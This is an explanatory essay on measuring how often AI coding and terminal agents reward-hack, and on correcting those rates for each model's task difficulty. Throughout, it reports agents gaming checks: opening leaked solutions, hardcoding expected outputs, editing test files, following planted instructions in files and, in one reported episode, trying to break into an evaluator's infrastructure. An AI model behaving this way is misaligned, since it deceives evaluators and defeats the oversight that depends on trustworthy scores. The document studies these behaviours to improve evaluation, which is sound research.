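# Matching task difficulty to each model when comparing how often AI agents misbehave

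## Why the same tasks test strong and weak models differently

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and reading and editing files. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, divides a coding agent into the model, which takes in and returns text, and the harness, ordinary software that runs the commands the model requests and passes back the results. Developers and outside institutes test agents on suites of tasks. Each task has a task environment, meaning the files, tools and permissions the agent gets, and usually a program that scores the result. In a typical coding task, the agent gets a copy of a software project and a description of a bug, and the score depends on whether the repaired code passes a set of tests.

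An agent can sometimes pass the tests without fixing the bug. Reward hacking means raising the measured score in a way that the task's designers did not intend. An exploit is a particular shortcut of this kind in a test environment.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) puts exploits into its environments on purpose. Each of its 89 command-line tasks has a folder containing the reference solution and the grading tests, with monitors that log every access. In one task, the agent has to crack the password of an encrypted archive. The instructions warned Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 that the environment might contain a leak and told it to solve the task as intended. It started honestly, trying passwords from a long list of known ones, and worked out that this would take hours. It then opened the reference solution. In its written reasoning, it distinguished looking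 up the intended method, which it thought was allowed, from looking up the answer itself. On a different task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote at the start that it would avoid leaked labels, and began training the text classifier that the task called for.

The harm rate is the share of runs in which the agent takes an action that the evaluators classed beforehand as unsafe or dishonest, whether or not the action succeeds. Failed attempts count because they are also evidence about behaviour. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, searched its own logs in 2025 and found that attempts were much more common than successes. Some agents, for instance, edited the test files of a coding benchmark, although the scoring system restores the originals before grading. Roth and colleagues found that when the instructions contained no warning, the share of runs in which agents opened the planted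 files ranged from 22.7 percent (Kimi K3) to 47.7 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro). These are raw harm rates, meaning that every model faced the same tasks and the rates were not corrected for how hard each model found them.

Evaluators usually want a harm rate to provide evidence of propensity, meaning how readily a model takes a harmful action in a given situation, as distinct from its ability to carry the action out. But two models working on the same task may not be in the same situation. Let p be the honest solve probability, the chance that a given model completes a given task legitimately. On the same task, p may be close to 1 for a strong model and close to 0 for a weak one. Sourav and Balwani (2026) encountered this problem in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, which studies errors in logical reasoning, not misconduct. They point out that a single difficulty level can yield almost no failures for one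 model and almost no successes for another. They therefore chose levels for each model separately, within its capability frontier, the range of difficulty in which it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

The mismatch matters for misconduct because an agent that can do the work has little need for an exploit. Gui found that models typically start honestly and look for a leaked answer only when they get stuck, and that they rarely do this on easy problems. Roth and colleagues also saw more hacking on tasks that took longer to solve, but half of the first hacks came within the first quarter of the run, which fits less well with the idea that agents hack because they are stuck. How much difficulty itself causes misconduct is still an open question, which Thaman (2026) studies in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* by stringing tasks into longer chains. If difficulty is even part of the cause, a shared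 suite gives the weaker model more reason to cheat.

### Two invented models

An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose two models misbehave only in runs they could not have completed honestly. The weak model misbehaves in 20 percent of those runs and the strong model in 30 percent, so the strong model has the higher propensity to misbehave. On a shared task suite, the weak model can complete 40 percent of its runs honestly and the strong model 90 percent. The table shows the results for 1,000 runs of each model, first on the shared suite and then on tasks chosen so that each model succeeds half the time.

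| Invented case | Runs within honest reach | Runs out of reach | Harmful runs | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, shared suite | 400 | 600 | 120 | 12% |
| Strong model, shared suite | 900 | 100 | 30 | 3% |
| Weak model, 50% success | 500 | 500 | 100 | 10% |
| Strong model, 50% success | 500 | 500 | 150 | 15% |

In this example, a model's harm rate is the share of its runs that are on tasks beyond its ability, multiplied by how often it misbehaves in those runs. On the shared suite, the weak model has six times as many such runs as the strong model but misbehaves in them two-thirds as often, so its harm rate is four times as high. Matching the success rates makes the share of such runs equal, and the weak model's harm rate is then two-thirds of the strong model's, although neither model has changed.

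Making the shared suite harder for both models does not reliably help. If the weak model could solve 5 percent of a harder suite and the strong one 50 percent, their raw harm rates would be 19 and 15 percent, which would still wrongly suggest that the weak model has the higher propensity to misbehave. The strong model has the higher raw harm rate only when it fails more than two-thirds as many tasks as the weak model.

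The same arithmetic applies to one developer's models over time. If the weak model's successor solves 90 percent of the original suite and still misbehaves in 20 percent of the runs it cannot complete, the raw harm rate drops from 12 to 2 percent with no change in propensity. The 2 percent is an accurate harm rate for the successor on this exact work, but the drop isn't evidence that the successor has become more honest when it gets stuck.

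### The falling rate in EvilGenie

This problem affects real benchmarks such as *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, November 2025), which uses 154 problems rated "hard" from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. For each problem, the agent gets ten minutes in a folder containing the problem statement, a template for the solution, most of the test cases with their expected outputs, and the script that runs them. It can read and edit all of these files. It can devise an algorithm, or it can cheat by copying the expected outputs into its program, making the program read them from the test file, or changing the tests. In the main comparison of commercial agents, the researchers looked for cheating using hidden test cases, a check for edited test files, and language models acting as judges, and then reviewed the flagged runs by hand.

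Of the 154 problems, 145 are unambiguous. In the other nine, the tests reject valid answers or contradict the problem statement. One asks for any pair of numbers that meets a certain condition. For the input 1, any pair (A, 1) is valid if A is a positive integer within the permitted range, but the test script accepts only (20250126, 1), which an agent could hardly guess. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5, hardcoded test answers on 0.7 percent of the unambiguous problems and 44.4 percent of the ambiguous ones. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so on 2.1 and 33.3 percent, respectively.

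Gabor and colleagues also ran a wider set of models in a common harness and plotted each model's rate of reward hacking against the share of problems it solved. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, hacking fell as capability rose, on both kinds of problem. In the November 2025 version of the paper, this trend rests on only three models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. The researchers say they cannot rule out that reward hacking was "pushed to harder tasks over time" rather than reduced, so the trend may not mean that Anthropic's training had made its models more honest.

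Their data cannot separate the two explanations, because both predict that newer models will hack less often on a fixed suite. Newer models may hack less at any given value of p, or they may hack as much as ever when p is low but face fewer problems where it is low. Telling these apart would require comparing the models' harm curves, which plot each model's harm rate against p, at the same values of p. A single rate per model only averages over problems with different values of p. The solve rate shows roughly how many problems each model failed, but not whether it came close or had no chance. When a run ends in a hack, we also can't tell whether the model could have solved that problem honestly.

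The published counts for the two commercial agents give some sense of how much task difficulty can affect the comparison. On the unambiguous problems, Claude Code hardcoded answers in three of 145 runs and Codex in one. But Claude Code ended 84 runs without a legitimate correct solution, against 33 for Codex. As a share of those runs, the hardcoding rates are nearly equal, at 3.6 and 3.0 percent. These counts are too small to support a firm conclusion, and the result also depends on what counts as harm. Gabor and colleagues keep a separate category for heuristic solutions, such as a program that solves small inputs by brute force and prints 0 for all large ones. Claude Code wrote 30 of these and Codex one. Including them raises the rates per run without a legitimate solution to about 39 percent for Claude Code and 6 percent for Codex, so a large gap remains even after the adjustment.

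The nine ambiguous problems are the nearest thing in EvilGenie to a test at equal difficulty, since greater skill helps little when the expected answer is arbitrary. Hacking fell on these problems too among the Anthropic models, which is some evidence, though weak, of a real drop in their propensity to hack. The researchers warn that rates based on nine problems are noisy, and in some of the nine the expected output follows an obvious rule, so a capable model can pass without cheating. Hardcoding an answer because the tests wrongly reject a valid one is also arguably a different act from faking an algorithm. The ranking of models depends on the problem set as well. Sonnet 3.7 stood out as the worst on the unambiguous problems, while OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more on the ambiguous ones. Finally, Gabor and colleagues suggest that the ten-minute limit may have stopped some agents before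 they realised that they could not solve a problem. The temptation to cheat is probably greatest in those runs.

### Other shared suites

EvilGenie no longer elicits much hacking from newer models. Roth and colleagues ran four frontier models of 2026 on it and saw hacking in at most 2 percent of runs. The same four hacked 78 to 100 percent of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the written specification, so no honest solution can pass. The two suites differ in more than difficulty, but testing on only one of them would give a very different picture of these models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, reported an earlier case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7 percent of runs on one suite and over 43 times as often on another. METR suggests harder tasks as one possible reason, but also notes that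 o3 could read the whole scoring function in the second suite.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) also found a falling trend. They measured how far agents' pass rates on visible tests exceeded their pass rates on hidden ones, over 30 large programming tasks. Stronger models showed smaller gaps, and the gaps widened as the tasks grew. Ability affects this measure in a second way, because a weak model can write honest but buggy code that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones.

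*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares raw rates of attempted cheating on cybersecurity tasks and finds no clear trend with capability. AISI takes this to mean that the details of training shape the behaviour, and not capability alone. That may well be right, but the raw rate could also stay flat if stronger models had fewer tasks they couldn't solve and cheated more often on those. In AISI's most striking episode, a configuration error had made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure.

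A raw comparison is much more reliable when two models solve about the same share of a suite. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, placed irrelevant instructions in files that agents would read during their tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 73 percent of the original tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 70 percent, but GPT-5.5 carried out the irrelevant instruction in 73 percent of the runs in which it saw one, and Opus 4.7 did so in 6 percent. A three-point difference in tasks solved is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The two models could still find different tasks hard, but that is a small concern when the gap is this wide.

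### Three corrections

In most comparisons of strong and weak models, evaluators have to correct for the difference in ability. They can use difficulty calibration, making the tasks easier or harder for each model until its p is near a chosen target, such as 50 percent. They can also keep the shared tasks, group them by each model's own p, and compare models only within the same group. Both methods rely on the sufficiency assumption, which is that a task's difficulty affects harm only through the model's own p. Evaluators can also avoid using p and count harm only among failed runs, as the rough calculations for Claude Code and Codex nearly did.

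## Choosing what the comparison holds equal

Difficulty calibration, grouping by p and counting harm among failed runs can rank the same two models differently, because each method holds something different equal. The harm curve, h(p), makes these differences easier to see. For one model in one test setup (a fixed set of exploits, instructions, tools and monitoring), h(p) is the share of runs in which the model takes a harmful action on tasks that it has probability p of completing legitimately. If h(0.5) = 0.15, the model misbehaves in 15 percent of its runs on tasks that it would complete legitimately half the time. The same model can have a different curve in another setup, for instance if the exploit is harder to find.

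The curve probably falls as p rises, at least over much of its range. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most models hacked games such as Wordle more often as the games got harder. But Gui found that more models tended to cheat on the tasks with the most variable scores, which lie near the edge of what the models can solve. An agent with no chance of success may just report that it failed, in which case its curve would peak at some p between 0 and 1.

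### Four harm rates

An evaluator can write each of the rates in terms of this curve.

| Rate | In terms of the harm curve | What an evaluator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Raw harm rate | Average of h(p) over the shared tasks, each at the model's own p | How often the model misbehaves on this particular work |
| Harm at a fixed p | h(p) at one target, such as h(0.5) | How often it misbehaves when it has that chance of honest success |
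| Harm over a common spread of p | Sum of w(p) × h(p), with the same weights w for every model | How often it would misbehave if every model had the same mix of good and poor chances |
| Harm among runs out of honest reach | Sum of h(p) over the tasks, divided by the sum of (1 − p), if all harm occurs in such runs | How often it misbehaves when honest work would have failed |

*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) similarly distinguishes success on the tasks an evaluator happened to use from success after reweighting those tasks to match a stated target population. It warns against reading a ranking on one as a ranking on the other.

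Let q(p) be the fraction of runs that are harmful among those the model could not have completed honestly, and r(p) the fraction among those it could. The raw harm rate is then h(p) = (1 − p) × q(p) + p × r(p), so q(p) equals h(p) divided by 1 − p only if r(p) is zero. In practice r(p) may be above zero. Gabor and colleagues describe a run in which Google's Gemini modified the test script, which they counted as reward hacking, although its program was correct and also passed the original script. That run counts toward the raw harm rate, but the model could have completed it honestly.

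It is also hard to know which runs those were. Clinical researchers face the same difficulty when they want a treatment's effect among patients who would complete whichever of two treatments they were given. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* explains that nobody can observe whether a patient would have completed both, so researchers need untestable assumptions to decide who belongs in the group. The same problem arises when an agent cheats halfway through a run.

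### When the target decides the ranking

Suppose model A has the harm curve h(p) = 0.3(1 − p) and model B has h(p) = 0.6(1 − p)². The table gives their harm rates at three values of p. It also gives the rates among runs that the model could not complete honestly, assuming all the harm occurs in those runs.

| Honest solve probability | A, all runs | B, all runs | A, runs out of reach | B, runs out of reach |
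|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 | 24% | 38.4% | 30% | 48% |
| p = 0.5 | 15% | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| p = 0.8 | 6% | 2.4% | 30% | 12% |

An evaluator who calibrates every task to 20 percent success will conclude that B is worse, one who picks 80 percent will conclude that A is worse, and one who picks 50 percent will find no difference. Each conclusion is correct for the success rate tested. Counting only the runs where the task is out of reach doesn't remove the disagreement, because B misbehaves in a larger share of those runs when its chance of success is low. The earlier example with two invented models avoided this problem only because the models' curves, 0.2(1 − p) and 0.3(1 − p), were proportional.

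Averaging over a common spread of p uses more of the curve, but the ranking can then depend on the weights. If a third of the tasks are at each of p = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, A's rate is 15 percent and B's is 18.6 percent. If instead 10 percent are at 0.2, 30 percent at 0.5 and 60 percent at 0.8, A's rate is 10.5 percent and B's is 9.8 percent.

Matching only the average success rate is weaker still. Suppose each model succeeds on half of its tasks. If every task has p = 0.5, both models have a harm rate of 15 percent. If half the tasks are certain successes and the other half are impossible, A's rate stays at 15 percent but B's rises to 30 percent. A's rate depends only on the average p because its curve is a straight line, but B's also depends on the spread because its curve bends.

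Epidemiologists have the same problem with age. To compare death rates between a young population and an old one, they take the rate in each age group, multiply it by that group's share of a fixed standard population, and add up the results. *Age Standardization in Health Statistics* (Katanoda, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reviews what happens when the standard changes. In South Korean county-level figures for breast cancer, one region fell from first place to twelfth and another rose from third to first when the standard changed from the country's 2000 population to its 2020 population.

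If the rates in all age groups follow parallel trends, the overall trend is the same under any standard, as Katanoda and colleagues point out. Similarly, if B's harm rate were twice A's at every p, it would be twice A's under any common spread. When the trends differ, a single average can hide a rise in one group. Colorectal cancer mortality among American men aged 30 and over fell overall from 2000 to 2023, but among those aged 30 to 54 it has risen since 2005. Likewise, a model whose harm rate falls on easy tasks and rises on hard ones could look safer on average.

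### The same work or harder work

There is a good case for not correcting for difficulty at all. Suppose a firm is choosing a model to handle a fixed stream of software bugs. Model A has a 20 percent chance of fixing each bug honestly, and model B has an 80 percent chance. With the curves above, A would misbehave in 240 of every 1,000 runs and B in 24. A comparison at p = 0.2 would rank B as the more dangerous model, even though B would misbehave a tenth as often as A on this firm's bugs. B is safer there partly because it is more capable, and the firm benefits whether or not B would also misbehave less on tasks equally hard for both models. For this decision, the right measure is the raw harm rate on the firm's own bugs.

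The firm may not keep giving B the same bugs, though. With a stronger model it can attempt harder work, and if B's new tasks have p = 0.2, its harmful runs rise from 24 to 384 per 1,000. The firm could not have predicted this from the old raw rate, because another model with the curve 0.12(1 − p) would also have 24 harmful runs per 1,000 at p = 0.8, but only 96 at p = 0.2. To forecast harm on harder work, an evaluator needs the model's misbehavior rate at low p and an estimate of how often future tasks will be that hard.

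There is some evidence that low rates on easier tasks can mislead. When Thaman kept the exploits the same but increased the honest work each task required, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0 to 1.8 percent. That increase is too small to be significant on its own, but none of the 13 models had a lower rate on the harder versions.

A stronger model's raw harm rate can fall just because the model gets stuck less often. This can happen even if general capability is "largely decoupled" from safety propensity, as *PropensityBench* (2025) reports. Whether to correct for it depends mainly on whether the evaluator wants to count that advantage. A buyer with a fixed workload should count it, but a developer should correct for it when testing whether a new training method made its model more honest.

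### What equal p has to mean

A corrected comparison depends on the sufficiency assumption. Write d for a task's difficulty and x for the rest of the test setup, including the exploit and the monitoring. For a given model M, the assumption is:

P(harm | M, d, x) = h(p; M, x), where p is M's chance of completing the task honestly.

So if the setup is fixed, any two tasks that give a model the same p must produce the same harm rate, whatever makes them difficult.

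This could easily fail. A model might solve a short puzzle half the time because it either spots the trick or doesn't, and complete a six-hour data migration half the time because small errors build up. The migration gives the model more chances to find an exploit, and using one would save far more work. If the model cheats in 10 percent of runs on the puzzle and 30 percent on the migration, h(0.5) has no single value. An evaluator who makes tasks harder by lengthening them would then get a different result from one who withholds hints. The early hacks that Roth and colleagues saw also raise doubt, since an agent may cheat before it has learned much about how likely it is to succeed.

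Comparing two models also requires assuming that models with the same p face the same temptation. This assumption could fail even if the sufficiency assumption holds for each model separately. A strong model may have p = 0.5 on a task with hundreds of steps and a weak one on a task with ten, so a shortcut saves the strong model more effort. The two may also judge their chances differently. An overconfident model may keep working honestly on a task it is about to fail, while one that underestimates itself may look for a shortcut. And a strong model may notice an exploit that a weak one would never find. In any of these cases, two models that would behave identically under the same temptation could have different harm rates at the same p.

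### Ability, difficulty and p

Psychometricians, who design and analyse tests of mental ability, have a standard way to relate p to difficulty. The item response model is:

P(success) = logistic(a(θ − b)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the task's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50 percent. The positive number a, called discrimination, sets how sharply that chance changes with the gap between ability and difficulty.

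Suppose a weak model has θ = 0, a strong one has θ = 2, and a = 1. On a task with b = 1, their chances of success are 27 and 73 percent. To bring the strong model down to 27 percent, the evaluator needs a task with b = 3, so that difficulty exceeds its ability by one unit, as it did for the weak model. But if that harder task has a = 2, the strong model's chance is only 12 percent. The evaluator therefore has to match p, not just the gap between ability and difficulty. If this formula for p is correct, the sufficiency assumption means that ability and difficulty can influence a given model's harm rate only through the product a(θ − b).

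A single ability score is a strong simplification because it implies that the stronger model has the better chance on every task, whereas one model may be better at cryptography and another at web development. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe a version of the form logistic(aθ − b) that allows several abilities. With one ability, its 50 percent point is at θ = b/a, so difficulty values from the two forms are not interchangeable. They also warn that an AI model's performance shifts systematically with the wording of a question and the sampling settings, while the standard statistical model treats such variation as random error. An evaluator's estimate of p from one prompt may not hold for another.

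A general capability score is easier to obtain than p, but it is only a rough substitute. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) combined scores on MMLU and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge, to adjust comparisons between agent-safety benchmarks and other tests. Across 20 models, the combined score had a rank correlation of 0.60 with success on simulated retail-service tasks. Models with similar academic scores could therefore have quite different chances of success on the same agent task, and the researchers caution that the combined score doesn't measure planning or tool use. Their study also shows that patterns across a handful of models are unstable. Two of the safety benchmarks appeared to trade off against each other in a sample of seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 in a sample of 18.

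### Putting propensity on a scale

In the item response model, more ability always raises the chance of success. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that propensities need a different model because too much or too little of one can cause failure. In one example, an AI model chooses between a certain $10, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The 50 percent chance has the highest expected value, $15. A reckless model may choose the 1 percent chance of $500, and an overcautious one may choose the certain $10.

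Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and multiply two logistic curves:

P(success) = A × logistic(a(θ − l)) × logistic(a(u − θ)).

In this formula, θ is the model's level of the propensity, such as risk aversion. Plotted against θ, the chance of success forms a hill, and A scales its peak to 1 midway between the limits. The researchers also make the slopes steeper when the limits are close together, so that the chance of success is about 50 percent at either limit. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary item response model. Capability is this special case, in which a higher level never lowers the chance of success.

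They tried this on four propensities, including risk aversion and the tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge, using system prompts to push models towards either extreme. The estimated levels mostly moved as intended. Adding propensities to a predictor based on 18 kinds of capability demand slightly improved its forecasts of which questions a model would get right. On benchmarks the predictor had not seen in training, its score rose by an average of 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On new questions from benchmarks it had seen, its score did not improve significantly.

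This work predicts correct answers, not misconduct, so it doesn't provide a harm curve. Its way of controlling for ability would also work poorly for cheating. The researchers wrote questions easy enough that ability would rarely limit the result, which makes sense for measuring a preference for red over blue. But easy tasks put every model near p = 1, and if agents cheat mainly when they are likely to fail, there would be little cheating to measure there. A follow-up paper, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), provides questions for 28 propensities, from conscientiousness to Machiavellianism. None of them is specifically a tendency to cheat when a task is hard, and the paper reports no propensity estimates for any AI system.

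Another option is to compare each model with itself. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, ran 23 models in 11 scenarios where they could engage in unsanctioned behaviour, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. They independently varied 12 features, including whether the model's goals conflicted with the humans' goals, and estimated how much each feature changed the odds of unsanctioned behaviour. Each combination of model and scenario had its own baseline. A rise from 1 to 2 percent in the rate of this behaviour counts about the same as a rise from 33 to 50 percent, because both roughly double the odds.

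Järviniemi and colleagues still find it particularly hard to draw conclusions about differences between models, partly because the models differ so much in capability. Task difficulty was not one of their 12 features, but an evaluator could treat it the same way. With the invented curves, lowering p from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the odds of harm about fivefold for model A and 25-fold for model B. B is far more sensitive to difficulty, even though it misbehaves less than half as often as A at p = 0.8.

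## Measuring how often a model would succeed honestly

Both difficulty calibration and grouping by p require an estimate of p, the chance that a model completes a task legitimately. Evaluators usually have a pass rate instead, which is the share of runs that earn full marks. An agent that cheats successfully also earns full marks, so evaluators can't use the pass rate to estimate p on tasks where cheating works.

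Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, compared how often models passed tasks with how often they solved them without cheating. They ran 22 models once each on 23 cybersecurity puzzles of medium difficulty and checked every run for cheating, using a language model, a pattern-matching program and, where those disagreed, a human reviewer. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5 percent of the puzzles on average but solved only 26.1 percent cleanly, meaning without any sign of cheating. GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles and solved two of them cleanly, so its pass rate was five times its clean solve rate. The ratio was 3.5 for Qwen 3.6 Plus, 3 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.4 for Claude Opus 4.8, but only 1.3 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the cheating was searching for solutions online, which the baseline instructions did not forbid. Whether or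 not this counts as cheating, a pass obtained this way is poor evidence that the model could have solved the puzzle itself.

Two models with the same pass rate may also have quite different values of p. Qwen 3.6 Max and GLM-5.1 each passed 12 of the 23 tasks. When Kouremetis and colleagues told the models to solve the tasks legitimately, Qwen solved 6 cleanly and GLM solved 13. With a harsher warning, Qwen solved 10 cleanly and GLM solved 14.

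Matching models on pass rate also exaggerates the difference between their harm rates. Suppose two models cheat only in runs they could not have completed honestly, one in 30 percent of those runs and the other in 10 percent, and cheating always earns full marks. At p = 0.5, their harm rates are 15 and 5 percent. If the evaluator instead adjusts the tasks until each model passes half the time, the true values of p are 29 and 44 percent, and the harm rates are 21 and 6 percent. The model that cheats more gets harder tasks because cheating raises its pass rate.

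METR (2026) ran into the problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, so it is in effect an estimate of where p falls to 50 percent. METR got about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

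### The runs in which the model cheated

To correct the pass rate for cheating, let c be the share of runs that the model solves cleanly, k the share in which it tries to cheat, and s the share of those cheating runs that it would otherwise have solved. If the honest runs would have ended the same way without an exploit in the environment, then:

p = c + k × s.

An evaluator can measure c and k but must make an assumption about s, because nobody can observe how a cheating run would have gone without the cheating. Using the clean solve rate as p assumes that s is zero, which is right if the model cheats only in runs it would otherwise have failed. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* instead reports a hack-free win rate, which is the share of games the model won among those in which it did not hack. This rate equals c / (1 − k), and it gives the right p only if the model would have succeeded as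 often in the cheating runs as it did in the honest ones.

These assumptions can't both hold unless c or k is zero. Take 100 runs of a task with p = 0.5, and suppose the model cheats in 25 of the 50 runs it would otherwise have failed. It solves the task in 50 of the remaining 75, so the hack-free win rate is 67 percent, which is too high because the excluded runs would all have been failures. The clean solve rate is correct, at 50 percent. Now suppose the model instead cheats in 25 runs at random, before it has learned anything about the task. On average, the hack-free win rate is then correct and the clean solve rate is too low, at 37.5 percent.

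The counts published by Kouremetis and colleagues show how much this choice matters. The table's first four percentage columns come from the baseline runs, and the last comes from runs with the instruction to solve the tasks legitimately.

| Model | Clean solve rate (s = 0) | Hack-free win rate | Upper limit (s = 1) | Pass rate | Clean solve rate, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 100% | 100% | 83% | 87% |
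| GPT-5.5 | 65% | 83% | 87% | 83% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 30% | 70% | 39% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 20% | 65% | 43% | 39% |
| All models | 26% | 39% | 59% | 42% | 36% |

Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 15 of the 23 tasks and solved the other eight, so its baseline runs are compatible with an average p anywhere from 35 to 100 percent. Its hack-free win rate at baseline (eight of eight) was higher than its clean solve rate with the instruction (20 of 23). For GPT-5.4, the hack-free win rate was lower, at two of ten honest runs against nine of 23 tasks with the instruction. With so few honest runs, chance could explain either difference.

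Overall, the clean solve rate at baseline seems to underestimate how often the models would succeed honestly. Excluding Grok 4.20, whose runs with the instruction ended before it had done any work, the models solved 44 more tasks cleanly with the instruction than without it. They had tried to cheat in 155 baseline runs. If the instruction only discouraged cheating, they could have succeeded honestly in at least 28 percent of those runs. This is some evidence against the simplest corrections, which assume that models misbehave only in runs where they could not have succeeded honestly.

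Some runs are hard to classify. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), Google's Gemini reached its answer without doing the work in 25.8 percent of 97 runs, but many other runs had no verdict. If Gemini gamed all of those, the rate would be 54.6 percent. Excluding the runs without a verdict gives 36.2 percent, which assumes that they resemble the rest. The paper reports the whole range, and reporting a range would suit p too. Detectors also miss some cheating, so AISI treats its detected cheating rates as lower bounds. A missed cheat that earned full marks is counted as a clean solve, which raises c.

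### Running a clean task

A more direct method is to remove the exploit and run the model on the clean task. The model has no way to cheat, so k is zero and the pass rate is p. The evaluator then measures harm on the original task.

This works only if the two versions are equally hard for a model that works honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that hiding the tests from coding agents cut successful cheating to near zero but also lowered their scores on the ordinary, solvable tasks. Programmers use tests to find their mistakes, so hiding the tests took away legitimate help. Some of the drop in scores could also have come from reduced cheating, since agents can cheat on solvable tasks too. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored the scores but did not stop every kind of cheating.

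If the clean version is harder than the original, the evaluator underestimates p and the model looks better behaved than it is. Suppose a model's harm curve is h(p) = 0.3(1 − p), and its true p is 0.7 with the tests available and 0.5 without them. It misbehaves in 9 percent of runs on the original version, but the evaluator records this as its harm rate at p = 0.5, where the true rate is 15 percent. The error can also change how the models rank if one relies on the tests more than another.

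*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of checks for repaired tasks. Luo and colleagues rebuild the task, replay the recorded exploit to confirm that it fails, and confirm that the reference solution still earns full credit. They then run new attempts and audit any passes by the original standard. The new attempts matter because blocking one route to protected information can leave another open. If no new attempt passes legitimately, they treat the task as sealed but not yet validated for reuse. This caution is important when estimating p, because a score of zero could mean that the task is too hard for the model or that the repair broke it.

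Telling the model not to cheat takes much less work than repairing tasks, but it leaves the exploit in place. The models that Kouremetis and colleagues tested still tried to cheat on 18.6 percent of tasks with the milder instruction and 8.5 percent with the harsher one. The wording might also affect honest work. Opus 4.8 solved 20 tasks cleanly with the milder instruction but only 14 with the harsher one, even though it did not cheat at all under the harsher one. That drop is larger than the researchers' allowance for chance, but with about twenty models in the study, one such drop could still occur by chance.

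### Regrading with hidden checks

Evaluators can also leave the exploit in place and grade the finished work again with tests that the agent never saw. This needs no extra runs, and it catches programs that handle only the visible cases. Gabor and colleagues held back up to ten test cases per problem in EvilGenie. On the unambiguous problems, no program with hardcoded answers passed all of the hidden cases. Three of Claude Code's 145 programs passed them with heuristics that do not solve the problem in general, because the tests covered it poorly. Two of its honest attempts passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Those two are false alarms if hidden-test failures are treated as signs of cheating, but it is mostly right to count them as failures when estimating p, since a program that misses an edge case has not solved the problem.

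Hidden tests are less useful when the agent has obtained a correct answer by cheating. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, GPT-Sol gamed 10 of its 21 recorded passes and Opus gamed 1 of 22. A second check of the final answer would have accepted any gamed answer that matched the reference. Reading the whole run helps only some of the time. When the researchers planted correct answers in runs that their detector had cleared, it flagged 36 of 38 runs with answers planted in one form, but only 2 of 45 with answers planted in another.

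Regrading also doesn't measure s. If an agent hardcodes the answers to a problem it could have solved, its program fails the hidden tests and the evaluator counts a failure, so the measured p is too low.

The hidden tests may also set a higher standard than the one the agent was trying to meet. In SpecBench, the visible tests check features of a program one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. Zhao and colleagues found that every model could reach the top score on the visible tests. A model that can do so honestly has little reason to cheat on them, even if its work usually fails the hidden tests. An evaluator who takes p from the hidden tests would overstate the model's temptation to cheat.

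### Predicting p from other models' results

An evaluator could predict p from how other models did, instead of running the model on every clean task. In *DARE*, Lee, Jung and Nam (2026) do something similar for software bugs. They define a task's difficulty as the share of agents that failed it, and predict it from 151 features of the task, such as the length of the bug report and the size of the reference fix. They train the predictor on three collections of tasks and test it on a fourth.

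The agents with public results differ between collections, so a predicted failure rate of 60 percent may be too high for the new one. Lee and colleagues correct for this with two anchor agents that have results on all four collections, one running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the other GPT-4o. They convert each predicted success rate to log-odds, z = log(success / failure), and fit this equation to the anchors' passes and failures on the new collection:

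log-odds that an anchor succeeds = α + βz ± δ.

Here α shifts all the predictions up or down, β spreads them out or pulls them together, and δ is half the gap between the anchors, with a plus sign for Claude and a minus sign for GPT-4o. The recalibrated prediction leaves out δ. For example, if the original prediction is 40 percent success and the fit gives α = 0.8, β = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the equation gives 69 percent for Claude and 45 percent for GPT-4o, and the recalibrated prediction is 58 percent. Because β is always positive, recalibration keeps the tasks in the same order.

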